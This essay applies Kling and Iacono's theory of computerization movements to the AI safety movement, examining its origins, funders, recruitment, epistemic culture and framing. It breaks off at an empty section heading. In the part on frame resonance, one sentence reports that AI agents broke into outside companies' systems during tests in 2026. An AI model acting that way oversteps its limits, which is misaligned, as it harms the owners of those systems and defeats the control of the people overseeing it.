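# AI Safety as a Computerization Movement: How Its Frames Spread

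## AI safety and the theory of computerization movements

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harms range from ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, through deliberate misuse, to a loss of human control over very capable systems. Researchers do the technical work of training models to do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities and studying how they arrive at their answers. There is also political work on the rules that companies and governments should adopt. Worry about losing control of AI began with a few writers and researchers and now has a research field, a lobby and a protest movement behind it. The phrase "AI safety" now appears in the policies of governments and large companies.

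In 1988, Rob Kling, a computer scientist who had turned to studying computers in organisations, and Suzanne Iacono published a theory of how ideas about computers win this kind of following. Their paper, *The Mobilization of Support for Computerization*, appeared in the journal *Social Problems*. They wanted to explain why American institutions were taking up computers so fast. The usual explanation was that firms sold useful machines to buyers who had worked out what the machines would save. Kling and Iacono added the influence of loosely organised movements of people who believed that computers would make a better society and who persuaded others to believe it. They called these computerization movements. *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements* (Hara and Rosenbaum, 2007) quotes their 1994 definition, in which advocates focus on computer-based systems "as instruments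 to bring about a new social ...".

### Why sales and savings were not enough

In a passage that Gimlin and Rule (1996) quote at length in *Computing and Social Change*, Kling and Iacono grant that vendors such as IBM, and their trade associations, could sway a particular company's purchase. But they thought vendors were too weak to account for the scale of computerization. Vendors "feed and participate in it; they have not driven it." The drive was partly economic and partly ideological. Popular writers such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, and academics such as the sociologist Daniel Bell, had told readers that an "information society" was on its way. This gave managers a general reason to computerize, beyond any calculation about a particular machine.

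Their five cases were urban information systems (databases and planning tools for city governments), artificial intelligence, instructional computing (computers in teaching), office automation and personal computing. The artificial intelligence case came decades before the present generation of chatbots. Hara and Rosenbaum point out that four of the five took place mostly inside organisations.

The theory grew out of disappointment with what computers did after people installed them. *Rob Kling remembered* (Kraemer, 2004) traces Kling's social analysis of computing to the URBIS project, a study of computing in local government. A few years before the movements article, Kling and Scacchi (1982) reported that careful studies of automated information systems had often found the expected direct benefits slow to appear. They blamed "discrete-entity" analysis, which treats the computer as separate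 from the work practices and organisation of labour around it. If forecasts of savings were so often wrong, savings could hardly be the only reason people kept buying computers. Robbin and Day stress in *On Rob Kling* that Kling still used economic models where they explained something, and criticised them where they left out the social side of a complicated technology.

Gimlin and Rule accept much of this but object to the word "movement". They suggest that "collective behavior" may be more exact, meaning a diffuse, self-reinforcing enthusiasm that resists any confrontation with evidence. The objection has some force, since a manager who buys computers because everyone else is buying them has not joined any group. But Kling and Iacono's account also includes groups that raise money and recruit, and "movement" is a reasonable word for those cases. Davenport and Horton, in *Computerization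 Movements as a Frame for E-Government Studies*, see the wider usage as a gain. In their reading, Kling and Iacono extended the study of movements beyond its old focus on grievance and resistance, and showed that a movement can also initiate change when political circumstances and interests align to a group's advantage.

### Terms from the study of social movements

Kling and Iacono took their idea of a movement from the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who thought that a lasting movement comes to resemble a small society, with its own customs, leaders, division of labour and values. They took from later sociologists the idea that movements struggle over meaning as well as laws or money. Four terms from this literature recur throughout the study of AI safety.

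A frame is a shared way of interpreting events, including what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. Suppose an office answers its letters three weeks late. People with one frame might see a paperwork problem, blame manual filing and recommend computers, while people with another might see a staffing problem, blame the budget and recommend hiring two clerks. David Snow and his colleagues brought the idea into movement research in 1986 and described how movements fit their frames to the people they hope to recruit.

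A movement organisation is a formal group that raises money, recruits and speaks for a movement. The movement also includes sympathisers, journalists and others who never join such a group.

Resource mobilisation is the gathering of the money, members, skills, time and contacts that collective action needs. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out the theory of that name in 1977, starting from the observation that discontent is common but movements are much rarer. In their view, whether discontent leads to a movement depends on whether somebody can gather the resources to act.

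Political opportunity covers the conditions outside a movement, such as a crisis or new allies, that make its success easier or harder. Davenport and Horton, for example, trace electronic government in Britain to a 1986 government report that opened the way to privatising government data, and to the ties between industry and government that grew afterwards under both main parties. Enthusiasts for electronic government therefore found officials who already wanted to contract work out.

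### The six features of a computerization movement

Hara and Rosenbaum identify six features of computerization movements in articles that Kling and Iacono wrote in the 1990s and in 2001. The first is a core technology, the computer system or family of systems around which the movement forms. The second is a set of organisations, which Kling and Iacono call computer movement organisations, that bring in resources, educate the public and supply recognised leaders who lend the movement their prestige and connections. These organisations also do interpretive work by amplifying current problems, explaining events and emphasising the advantages of a changed society.

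Third, a movement has a historical trajectory. It starts in a particular time and place and gathers momentum. Some movements then grow steadily, some stagnate and later revive, and some die with their technology, as happened with the picturephone, a video telephone that AT&T promoted from 1964 and withdrew in 1978. The number of organisations in a movement rises and falls with money and circumstances, and groups that cooperate in one period may oppose each other in the next.

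The fourth feature is organised opposition. The fifth and broadest is collective action, which includes the movement's frames and public discourse, its ideology and myths, and the practices of the organisations that adopt the technology. The ideology may be revolutionary or reformist.

The sixth feature is scope. A general movement promotes a technology that could transform entire societies. Iacono and Kling's example in 2001 was internetworking, the linking of computers into the internet. A specific movement, such as office automation, works in a narrower field. Specific movements may be only loosely linked, but together they make up the general one. Hara and Rosenbaum find this division too coarse and also reject the requirement that a movement's ideology be hopeful.

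### Five utopian beliefs

Kling and Iacono thought that the ideologies of these movements had so much in common that one label, "technological utopianism", would do for all of them. Its core consists of five beliefs, which Hara and Rosenbaum list in this order:

1. A reformed world depends centrally on computer-based technologies.
2. Better computer-based technologies can reform society further.
3. More computing is better than less, and nothing in principle limits where computing is appropriate.
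4. Nobody loses from computerization.
5. The main barrier to social reform through computing is uncooperative people.

Few advocates would endorse such a list. Its items are assumptions, often unspoken, that show in what people leave out. *Computerization Movements and Technology Diffusion* (Urquhart, 2009), a review of a book of studies in Kling's tradition, gives the example of automated mortgage underwriting, in which software took over part of the decision to lend. The American lending industry promoted it for its productivity, and it may well have cut the cost of making a loan, but nobody had challenged the belief that no one loses from computerization. Urquhart observes, in light of the sub-prime crisis, that the industry might have given more thought to whether a large number of less reliable borrowers could keep up their payments.

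The fifth belief, that the only obstacle is people who will not cooperate, protects the other four because users can be blamed when a system disappoints. Davenport and Horton found this pattern in many studies of newly installed systems, which described "organisational culture" as a barrier to the technology's benefits.

According to Kling and Iacono, whom Davenport and Horton quote, these beliefs also help to justify relatively high spending on computers, and they set adopters' expectations about what to use computers for and how to organise access to them. Similarly, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, the shared vision of a "computer revolution" was a central part of how an unfamiliar machine became normal equipment in the American workplace.

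The list has a weakness as a diagnostic tool. Urquhart applied it to a different cause, free public access to scholarly journals, and it fitted with hardly any changes: open access is central to reform, there should be more of it, no one loses, and for-profit publishers are the uncooperative people. Many reforming causes, some of them well founded, would also fit. A match with the five beliefs identifies a style of advocacy but does not show whether the advocates are right.

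### From frame to discourse to practice

Kling and Iacono connected large visions of technology with what happens in a particular workplace through the technological action frame, a shared understanding of what a technology is for, which problems it solves and what counts as working. Hara and Rosenbaum trace the idea to Wiebe Bijker, a scholar of how social groups shape technologies, while Davenport and Horton trace it to earlier work by Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash on how people in the same organisation make sense of a common system. A frame includes key problems, accepted strategies for solving them and the range of solutions people will regard as satisfactory, along with theories, tacit know-how and model examples that newcomers can copy.

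A frame of this sort begins among a technology's designers, sellers and keenest users. It enters public discourse when journalists, consultants, researchers and officials write and speak in its terms, usually for audiences who have never used the technology. The discourse then reaches organisations that have their own reasons to follow it. Managers use it to decide what to buy and what to tell their staff. When they set up the technology, they put the frame into practice and adapt it to local work. What they learn can in turn change the discourse.

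Practical experience with a technology is slow to change public discourse about it. Iacono and Kling wrote in 2001 that this discourse may "misrepresent actual practice for long periods of time", and the studies suggest several reasons. One is that a frame succeeds if it helps different groups make sense of a technology in their own settings, which it can do without being accurate. Another is that the people who know the difficulties are often not the people who address the public. Davenport and Horton distinguish communities of interest, which shape policy before a system exists, from communities of practice, which have to make it run. Outsiders hear mainly from communities of interest, which simplify the task and play down the risks. Members of communities of practice talk among themselves about features that do not work and ways around them.

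Application and evaluation procedures help keep the two apart. Davenport and Horton, who took part in several European projects on electronic government, report that the standard application form required applicants to describe their work in the dominant rhetoric and their goals in terms of approved workflow models. Evaluators then checked the functions specified in the plan, which left little room for what users had discovered. The projects rarely produced anything ready for market, but the partnerships between industry, officials and universities survived and went on to submit new proposals.

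In October 2004 *The Economist* described a large computer project for Britain's National Health Service as part of a familiar pattern, in which government IT projects ran late and over budget and then failed to deliver the promised benefits. A few contractors kept winning such work even after paying fines. Davenport and Horton suggest that this was less irrational than it looked if the government valued privatisation above quality of service. That is an inference about motives, and the same facts would fit a simpler explanation, that few other firms could take on contracts of that size.

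According to Urquhart's summary, when the gap between promise and use persists, researchers and the media begin to argue about it, and the argument produces new frames that eventually replace the dominant one. Excuses may come first. The handheld organisers of the 1990s, known as PDAs, sold far below the expectations their promoters had raised, and a round of explanations for the lack of progress followed. *Book Review*, Tonkin's account of the same book, repeats a contributor's joke that the PDA, which was supposed to become an unnoticed part of daily life, had generally ended up in a desk drawer.

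### Office automation, from promise to use

Office automation was a computerization movement built on the promise that computers would take over work from secretaries, clerks, accountants and some managers, and do it faster and more cheaply. This technological action frame combined a problem (costly clerical labour), a remedy (machines that could do the same work) and a test of success (the same output from fewer staff). Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin calculated in 1986 that intensive automation, including computing, would let the economy produce the same goods with over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000.

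Computers made up a third of American industry's investment in durable equipment by 1982, according to a 1987 review by Franke, which Gimlin and Rule quote. The review found no conclusive evidence that the money had earned a profit. One study it covered compared 138 wholesalers and found higher returns on assets among those without computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computing was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and in 1995 Thomas Landauer judged that most business investments in computers had returned less than bonds would have. But Lichtenberg studied more than 220 large companies between 1988 and 1991 and found substantial excess returns to computer spending, and Brynolfsson and Hitt reached a similar result for 380 large firms over roughly the same years.

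Gimlin and Rule explain how such evidence could bear on Kling and Iacono's theory. If firms computerize because they have compared costs, then the firms that invest most should gain most in efficiency and cut the most staff. If firms act on a shared conviction, computing will spread just as widely, but productivity and employment may move in any direction. Finding that profitable firms own more computers doesn't settle the question, because a profitable firm can afford equipment that makes it look modern. Its computers may be a form of consumption, paid for with profits it earned for other reasons. A researcher has to follow the same firms over time to see whether the computers or the profits came first.

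The productivity figures count against the explanation that proven savings sold the machines, because buyers spent heavily for years before anyone could show that savings existed. The figures give less support to the rival sociological explanation. Both of the favourable studies used data from 1987 onwards, so the gains may have been real but late, and economists were already arguing about how soon new equipment should produce gains. The sociological explanation is also compatible with both good and bad productivity figures, so bad ones cannot confirm it. Evidence on how managers decided supports it better. Many organisations had no clear proof either way, and according to the school of sociology known as the New Institutionalism, organisations in that position tend to copy the visible features of those they would like to resemble.

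### Opposition

A counter-movement is an organised movement that forms to oppose the claims or goals of another. Kling and Iacono made such opposition one of the six standard features of a computerization movement, but it is the least well established of them. Hara and Rosenbaum acknowledge that it may be the one feature some movements lack, and Davenport and Horton listed counter-movements among the problems that researchers on electronic government had yet to study.

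The theory offers reasons why opponents of computing had trouble organising. In a 1984 article, Kling and Iacono had already described computing projects as a political process in which key actors built support and quieted opposition. Inside an organisation, a large project threatens people who stand to lose power, resources or influence, and under the fifth utopian belief their objections count as a failure to cooperate. Kling also warned that outside analysts who questioned the arguments for such projects sometimes came into conflict with powerful organised interests.

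Kling criticized forecasts of catastrophe as readily as sales talk. He wrote about "utopian and dystopian stories" as two genres of writing about computers and concluded, as Robbin and Day report, that computer professionals were inclined to believe the most extreme versions of either. He objected that both genres rested on too little evidence and that many of the stories left out people and the social order.

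## Is AI safety a computerization movement?

Kling's impatience with dystopian stories makes AI safety an awkward case for his theory. The movements he and Iacono studied promised a better society through computers, while the best-known story in AI safety ends in human extinction. The theory fits the promotion of AI much more easily. In *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*, Han, Gstrein and colleagues (2025) compare today's push for AI with earlier computerization movements and find that it has followed a similar course from origin through momentum to diffusion. They conclude that shared beliefs and visionary ideals have influenced the adoption of AI as much as technical innovation has. In their account, AI draws on the infrastructure of Big Data, the drive to collect and analyse very large data sets. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015) classed Big Data as a computerization movement, largely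 because of the alliances formed around it by businesses, universities and governments.

Both works are about people who promote a technology. No published study appears to have applied the theory to people who warn about AI, so the test below is an original application, and some of its placements are open to dispute.

### Origins among enthusiasts

AI safety began among people who wanted powerful AI to arrive sooner. In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than humans at any cognitive task. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005 because its staff had come to think it might cause great harm or even wipe people out. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos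 and Schiff trace both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Members of the two institutes exchanged ideas on mailing lists for more than a decade, and Bostrom drew on those ideas in his book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a much wider public.

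Early arguments for AI safety combined hope and alarm. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 appeal in which the Singularity Institute told donors that creating smarter-than-human AI was the most effective way to do good with a given sum of money. A year later Bostrom calculated that colonising nearby galaxies one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ human lives to the future. He nevertheless argued that a person who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed, because delay loses a small part of the future, while an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) could lose all of it. Bostrom still wanted the technology, and he urged caution because he expected so much from it.

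The same circle helped start the companies that now build the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became their company's first investor. Legg has since said that safety was a large part of his motivation. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting it in 2015, and *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, counts the writings of AI "doomers" among the things that inspired Sam Altman to found it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless about safety. Founders' accounts of their own motives deserve some caution, since a stated concern for safety may also have helped them hire researchers. The introduction to Thiel is firmer evidence because it led to an investment.

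### Money

McCarthy and Zald's argument that movements depend on resources more than on discontent fits AI safety, because its resources have come from very few people. A small group of private donors paid for the first institutes. In the 2010s the field attracted effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and whose donors gave far more. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

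In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, became another large source of funding. He committed a great deal of money to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund, the grant-making body linked to his exchange, FTX. When FTX went bankrupt later that year, the fund's staff resigned and the fund dissolved. The field lost grants it had counted on, but it kept its other funders and continued to grow.

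Giving has risen steeply since. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, gives estimates for the other main funders.

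| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
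| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

These numbers are rough. The Longview figure for 2026 is twice what the adviser moved in the first half of the year, some money appears in more than one row, and the estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than its own total. Including the smaller funders, the entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the 2025 total and should supply over half of the 2026 total, so the field still depends heavily on one organisation's judgement.

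That judgement rests partly on a forecast that transformative AI could arrive within the next few years, which Coefficient Giving gives as its reason for moving quickly. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend. The speed of the movement's growth therefore depends on a belief about when transformative AI will arrive, and if that belief is wrong, much of this money will have been granted with less scrutiny than it could have had.

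### Recruits

Funders also pay to bring people into the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes a team whose job is to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. Its grants have gone to MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, to the course provider BlueDot Impact, to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and to university student groups.

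The field had an estimated 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled, from about 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500. Recruits are also no longer all young. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to move into the field from other industries, and with seven people who run its organisations or training. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations, and thinks that many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting one.

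### How the field decides what it knows

The recruits enter a community with its own ways of arguing and publishing. Much of this developed on LessWrong, a shared blog based on a set of essays by Yudkowsky, where members value explicit reasoning, quantified beliefs and a readiness to accept unwelcome conclusions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They applied the idea of an epistemic culture, the values and methods a group uses to produce what it counts as knowledge, to four sites: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

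Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that several overlapping communities have merged into one. Its members came from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority. In the merged group, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes a job building language models and then reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. Members like this carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

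Forecasting and prizes show how funders take part in this process. Metaculus, a website where people submit and score predictions, keeps a set of 48 questions on AI safety. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI, with a panel of proven forecasters among the judges. Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, later added that payment had become very unlikely after the bankruptcy and directed entrants to Open Philanthropy's planned 2023 contest. In 2026, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced a competition with about $200,000 in prizes for methods of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge. Such contests protect against groupthink by inviting outsiders to challenge what a funder believes, but the funder still chooses the question and usually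 the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues studied sites that the community runs, where cohesion is easy to find, and the wider field is now less cohesive than their account suggests. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% of those accepted so far in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 150 of 954 in 2026. The count will have missed some links, but most of the growth in published research still seems to come from people whom the movement did not train or fund.

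*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also provides some evidence on how these researchers check each other's work. Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in substance. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

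The field's own members have given a sharp account of its habits. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts that covered, among other questions, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The interviews were loosely structured and the interviewer grouped the answers by theme, so a count of eight means that at least eight people held a view, and the other nine may never have discussed it.

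Nine respondents thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger replied that theory had been the best option before there were capable general models to experiment on. Eight thought the field was too insular. Their complaints were that it was quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, and that it published on forums instead of in journals, neglected the social sciences and used jargon. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because insiders preferred to be around people who thought like them. Four respondents said that too many members deferred to a few leading thinkers.

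The field's relations with AI companies also troubled them. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, since competition among the three may bring AGI sooner and encourage them to cut corners. Daniel Filan compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good on balance, because the release of ChatGPT got policymakers' attention.

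All 17 participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticisms of it. The study is therefore a poor guide to how common these opinions are. But people who accept the movement's central claim have little reason to exaggerate its faults. They described a close-knit group with strong internal authorities, and Ahmed and colleagues found the same using a different method.

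### The six features

AI safety clearly has two of Kling and Iacono's six features, movement organisations and a historical trajectory. It started small around 2000, had a setback in 2022 and then grew rapidly.

The core technology of AI safety is harder to name than that of office automation, which formed around office computers that its advocates wanted people to buy. AI safety formed around AI, but many of its members would like to slow AI down. The tools that safety researchers build and urge others to adopt are a better candidate. The largest groups of safety papers at the main conferences since 2019 concern interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), training models to behave as intended, and defending them against hostile inputs. Company engineers can install and use such methods like any other software. These methods are of no use without AI, so the movement's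 tools depend on the technology it fears.

AI safety faces organised opposition, both from researchers who think talk of extinction draws attention from present harms and from people who want AI to develop faster. Its supporters also act collectively. The movement has its own frames and vocabulary, and Campos and Schiff note that terms from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, such as "alignment", passed into ordinary research and policy. Some of its practices have also spread, and companies and governments now test models for dangerous abilities before release.

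Hara and Rosenbaum thought personal computing had joined internetworking as a second general movement. AI can now reasonably be called a third. AI safety is narrower in scope and is better described as a specific movement within AI. Its forecasts cover all of humanity, but its practical work takes place in a limited number of laboratories, offices and legislatures.

### The five beliefs

AI safety shares the belief that computer-based technology will be central to a changed world. Unlike Kling and Iacono's enthusiasts, its members leave open whether the change will be a reform or a disaster. Many hold a conditional version of the next belief, that better technology can improve society further. Jaan Tallinn's funding priorities, for example, include AI tools for health care and for assisting human intelligence. Technical safety research is also based on the assumption that the cure for dangerous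 AI is better AI. Elmore saw some wishful thinking in this, since people who enjoy technical work would naturally like a technical answer.

The movement is divided over whether more computing is better than less. Tallinn also wants speed limits on AI, certification of data centres, veto committees and off-switches, which amount to limits on computing itself. In the 2024 interviews, three experts called the campaign for a pause in AI development a mistake and one supported it. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study, make progress more abrupt once the pause ended, and push research to places with looser rules. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets, so even people who fear the largest systems are buying more computing to study them.

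The one belief that AI safety rejects outright is that no one loses from computerization, since its central warning is that everyone might lose. But the extinction story, like the utopian one, leaves out how gains and losses will fall on different groups, because if AI kills everybody, it does not matter who was rich or poor, employed or replaced. Two of the 17 experts made a related point when they criticised colleagues for treating extinction as so important that other harms hardly counted.

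AI safety has an altered form of the belief that uncooperative people are the main barrier. Many in the field long thought the main barrier was technical and expected little from governments or the public. Three of the experts called this attitude an error. Those who now want regulation are more likely to blame developers who refuse to slow down. AI safety advocates do not ask ordinary users to give up their objections, which was the main use of this belief in office automation.

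### Five scales instead of one type

AI safety is not a case of technological utopianism, because it rejects one of that ideology's beliefs and only partly shares three others. Under the original theory, this would be a serious obstacle to calling it a computerization movement. It matters less under Hara and Rosenbaum's revision, which dropped the requirement of a hopeful ideology because the public regards some movements around computers, such as spamming and virus writing, as harmful.

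Two researchers began with 34 movements listed by a 2005 research workshop, added some that the public disliked and removed those that did not fit their definition, which left 41. Each researcher rated every movement on five scales, based on popular discourse about it, and they discussed their differences until they agreed. The scales were internal to external (whether people use the technology inside or outside organisations), market-driven to non-market-driven, wide to narrow, stand-alone to bundled, and positive to negative. Clustering software then found groups that had almost nothing in common with one another. For example, office computing and telecommuting were in one group, and hacking and online stalking were in another.

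Hara and Rosenbaum's 41 computerization movements included artificial intelligence, which they described as still in research and development and familiar only to a small number of practitioners. That description was reasonable in 2007 but is badly out of date now. They allowed for such shifts along their scales. Digital photography, for example, began with a single device and became a bundle of linked technologies. They also included information privacy and cybersecurity, so their revised category already covered movements that try to protect people from the effects of computing.

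AI safety belongs near the middle of the scale from internal to external, somewhat towards the internal end. Hara and Rosenbaum placed movements on this scale according to where people use the technology. Staff at AI developers and testing organisations are the main users of safety methods, but protesters, forum members and officials also take part in the movement, and the public is supposed to benefit.

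The AI safety movement is more non-market than market-driven, because philanthropy pays for most of its own organisations. But it is probably becoming more market-driven. AI companies employ many safety researchers and have a commercial interest in models that behave predictably, and the OpenAI Foundation's money depends on the value of OpenAI.

The wide-to-narrow scale measures how much of the population a movement affects. A workforce of about a thousand with its own vocabulary is narrow, and AI safety would have been near the narrow end in 2010. Its tools now shape products that the general public uses, and its warnings appear regularly in the news, so it can fairly be placed around the middle.

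*Stand-alone or bundled.* AI safety is clearly bundled. It combines training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, interpretability and security, none of which would be enough alone.

AI safety fits badly on Hara and Rosenbaum's scale from positive to negative, which uses the public's view of a movement's effects as a guide to whether its ideology is utopian or dystopian. The two usually coincide, as with spammers, who do harm and have no hopeful vision to offer. But AI safety forecasts disaster and aims to prevent it, and most people would count preventing a disaster as positive even if they doubted it was coming. A single point on the scale would hide the difference between the movement's positive aim and its negative forecast.

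This placement affects how to judge AI safety's success, because Hara and Rosenbaum argued that different types of movement need different tests. Sales are the wrong measure for a movement that the market does not drive. Public recognition suits wide movements, and the adoption of organisational policies suits internal ones. Both tests are relevant to AI safety because it sits near the middle of those scales. For negative movements, their test is new legislation, such as the American anti-spam law of 2003. They called this a paradoxical sign of success, since the law restrained the movement that had provoked it. Laws that restrain AI developers would not be a paradoxical sign of success for AI safety, because many of its members are asking for them.

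### A wing, a counter-movement or both

The case for calling AI safety a wing of the AI movement begins with its founders, who wanted AGI before they feared it, and with the AI companies that some of its adherents later started. Gleiberman holds that transhumanists took up safety as a strategy while they continued to promote the same technologies, but the case doesn't depend on that claim about motive. People who warn that AI could end humanity agree with its promoters that AI will be enormously powerful, and Adam Gleave, one of the 17 experts, counted creating hype about AI among the movement's big mistakes. Members who take jobs at AI companies to make their models safer also help those companies build products that people will trust and buy.

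PauseAI is plainly a counter-movement, and so are campaigns for speed limits and off-switches. The label fits the older institutes less well. MIRI began with the goal of building AGI, and Elmore believed it had never given up that goal and had only put safety first. Researchers who want to align a superintelligent system likewise accept the goal but oppose how companies are pursuing it.

AI safety is therefore best described as both, with different groups on each side. Campos and Schiff compare it to elite-led efforts such as nuclear safety, and extending their comparison helps here. Engineers who work to prevent reactor accidents and campaigners who want reactors closed both worry about radiation, but they belong to separate movements, and nobody expects them to agree about a new power station. In AI, the two groups share a name, many books and some donors. Filan distinguished between an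 inside game, which changes companies by joining them, and an outside game, which puts pressure on them from outside. He said environmentalists mostly play the outside game against oil companies, while AI safety has mostly played the inside game.

The largest recent grants suggest that he is still right, since none of them went to a campaign to stop the technology. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

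## How AI safety describes the problem and the remedy

People who join AI companies to make their models safer and people who protest outside those companies agree that advanced AI could do enormous damage. They disagree about who is responsible and what should happen next. Sociologists of social movements treat these as separate questions because a group can win agreement on one but not another. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into three tasks: diagnosis, prognosis and motivation.

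### Diagnosis, prognosis and motivation

Diagnosis means identifying a problem and deciding who or what has caused it. In the 1980s everyone in the nuclear disarmament movement feared nuclear war, but peace groups disagreed about what caused the threat. Some blamed moral decline, runaway technology or the defence industry, and others blamed capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or one or both superpowers.

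Prognosis means proposing a remedy and a plan for achieving it. The diagnosis tends to limit which remedies a group will consider. A group that blames the defence industry, for example, is unlikely to propose that the industry regulate itself. Groups within one movement often disagree most about the remedy. American opponents of the death penalty split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time.

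Motivation means giving people reasons to join. Benford found that disarmament activists gave four: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was right. Activists who dwelt on how terrible and close nuclear war was became less confident that they could prevent it, and they kept going by treating protest as a duty. AI safety advocates face the same difficulty when they forecast human extinction.

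Benford and Snow also distinguish getting people to agree with a movement from getting them to act for it, which they describe as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades".

### What makes a frame resonate

A frame resonates to the extent that its audience finds it credible and important. Benford and Snow argue that credibility depends partly on whether a movement's actions match its words. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed non-violence but used tactics that broke with the non-violent tradition, which limited its chances of wider support. Events must also look like evidence for the frame, at least to the people the movement hopes to recruit. Speakers' standing also matters, so disarmament groups invited former members of the defence establishment, including Admiral Eugene Carroll, to address their rallies.

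AI safety has well-regarded advocates, including some of the scientists who made modern AI possible. The evidence for its warnings is growing, since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. Its weak point is consistency, because several of the people who warn most prominently about AI also run companies that build it.

A credible frame may still seem unimportant. Benford and Snow relate a frame's importance to how central the movement's values are in people's lives, how well the frame matches their everyday experience, and whether it fits their culture's existing stories. Almost everyone values survival, and science fiction has made the story of extinction by AI familiar, but nobody has everyday experience of it.

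Polletta and Chen (2011) add that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to persuade. They cite a study by Daniel Cress and David Snow, which compared fifteen organisations working on behalf of homeless people and found that a well-articulated diagnosis and remedy best explained which of them achieved their goals. Complaining of "homelessness" and blaming "the government" was too vague, but a group had a usable frame if it complained of conditions in shelters and told the people running them what to correct.

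Benford and Snow offer most of their claims about resonance as hypotheses, and they note that few researchers have studied frames that failed. This creates a risk of circular reasoning, in which researchers attribute a frame's success to its resonance and then cite that success as proof that it resonated. Polls and message tests measure resonance separately, though they have problems of their own.

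### Four texts, 2023 to 2025

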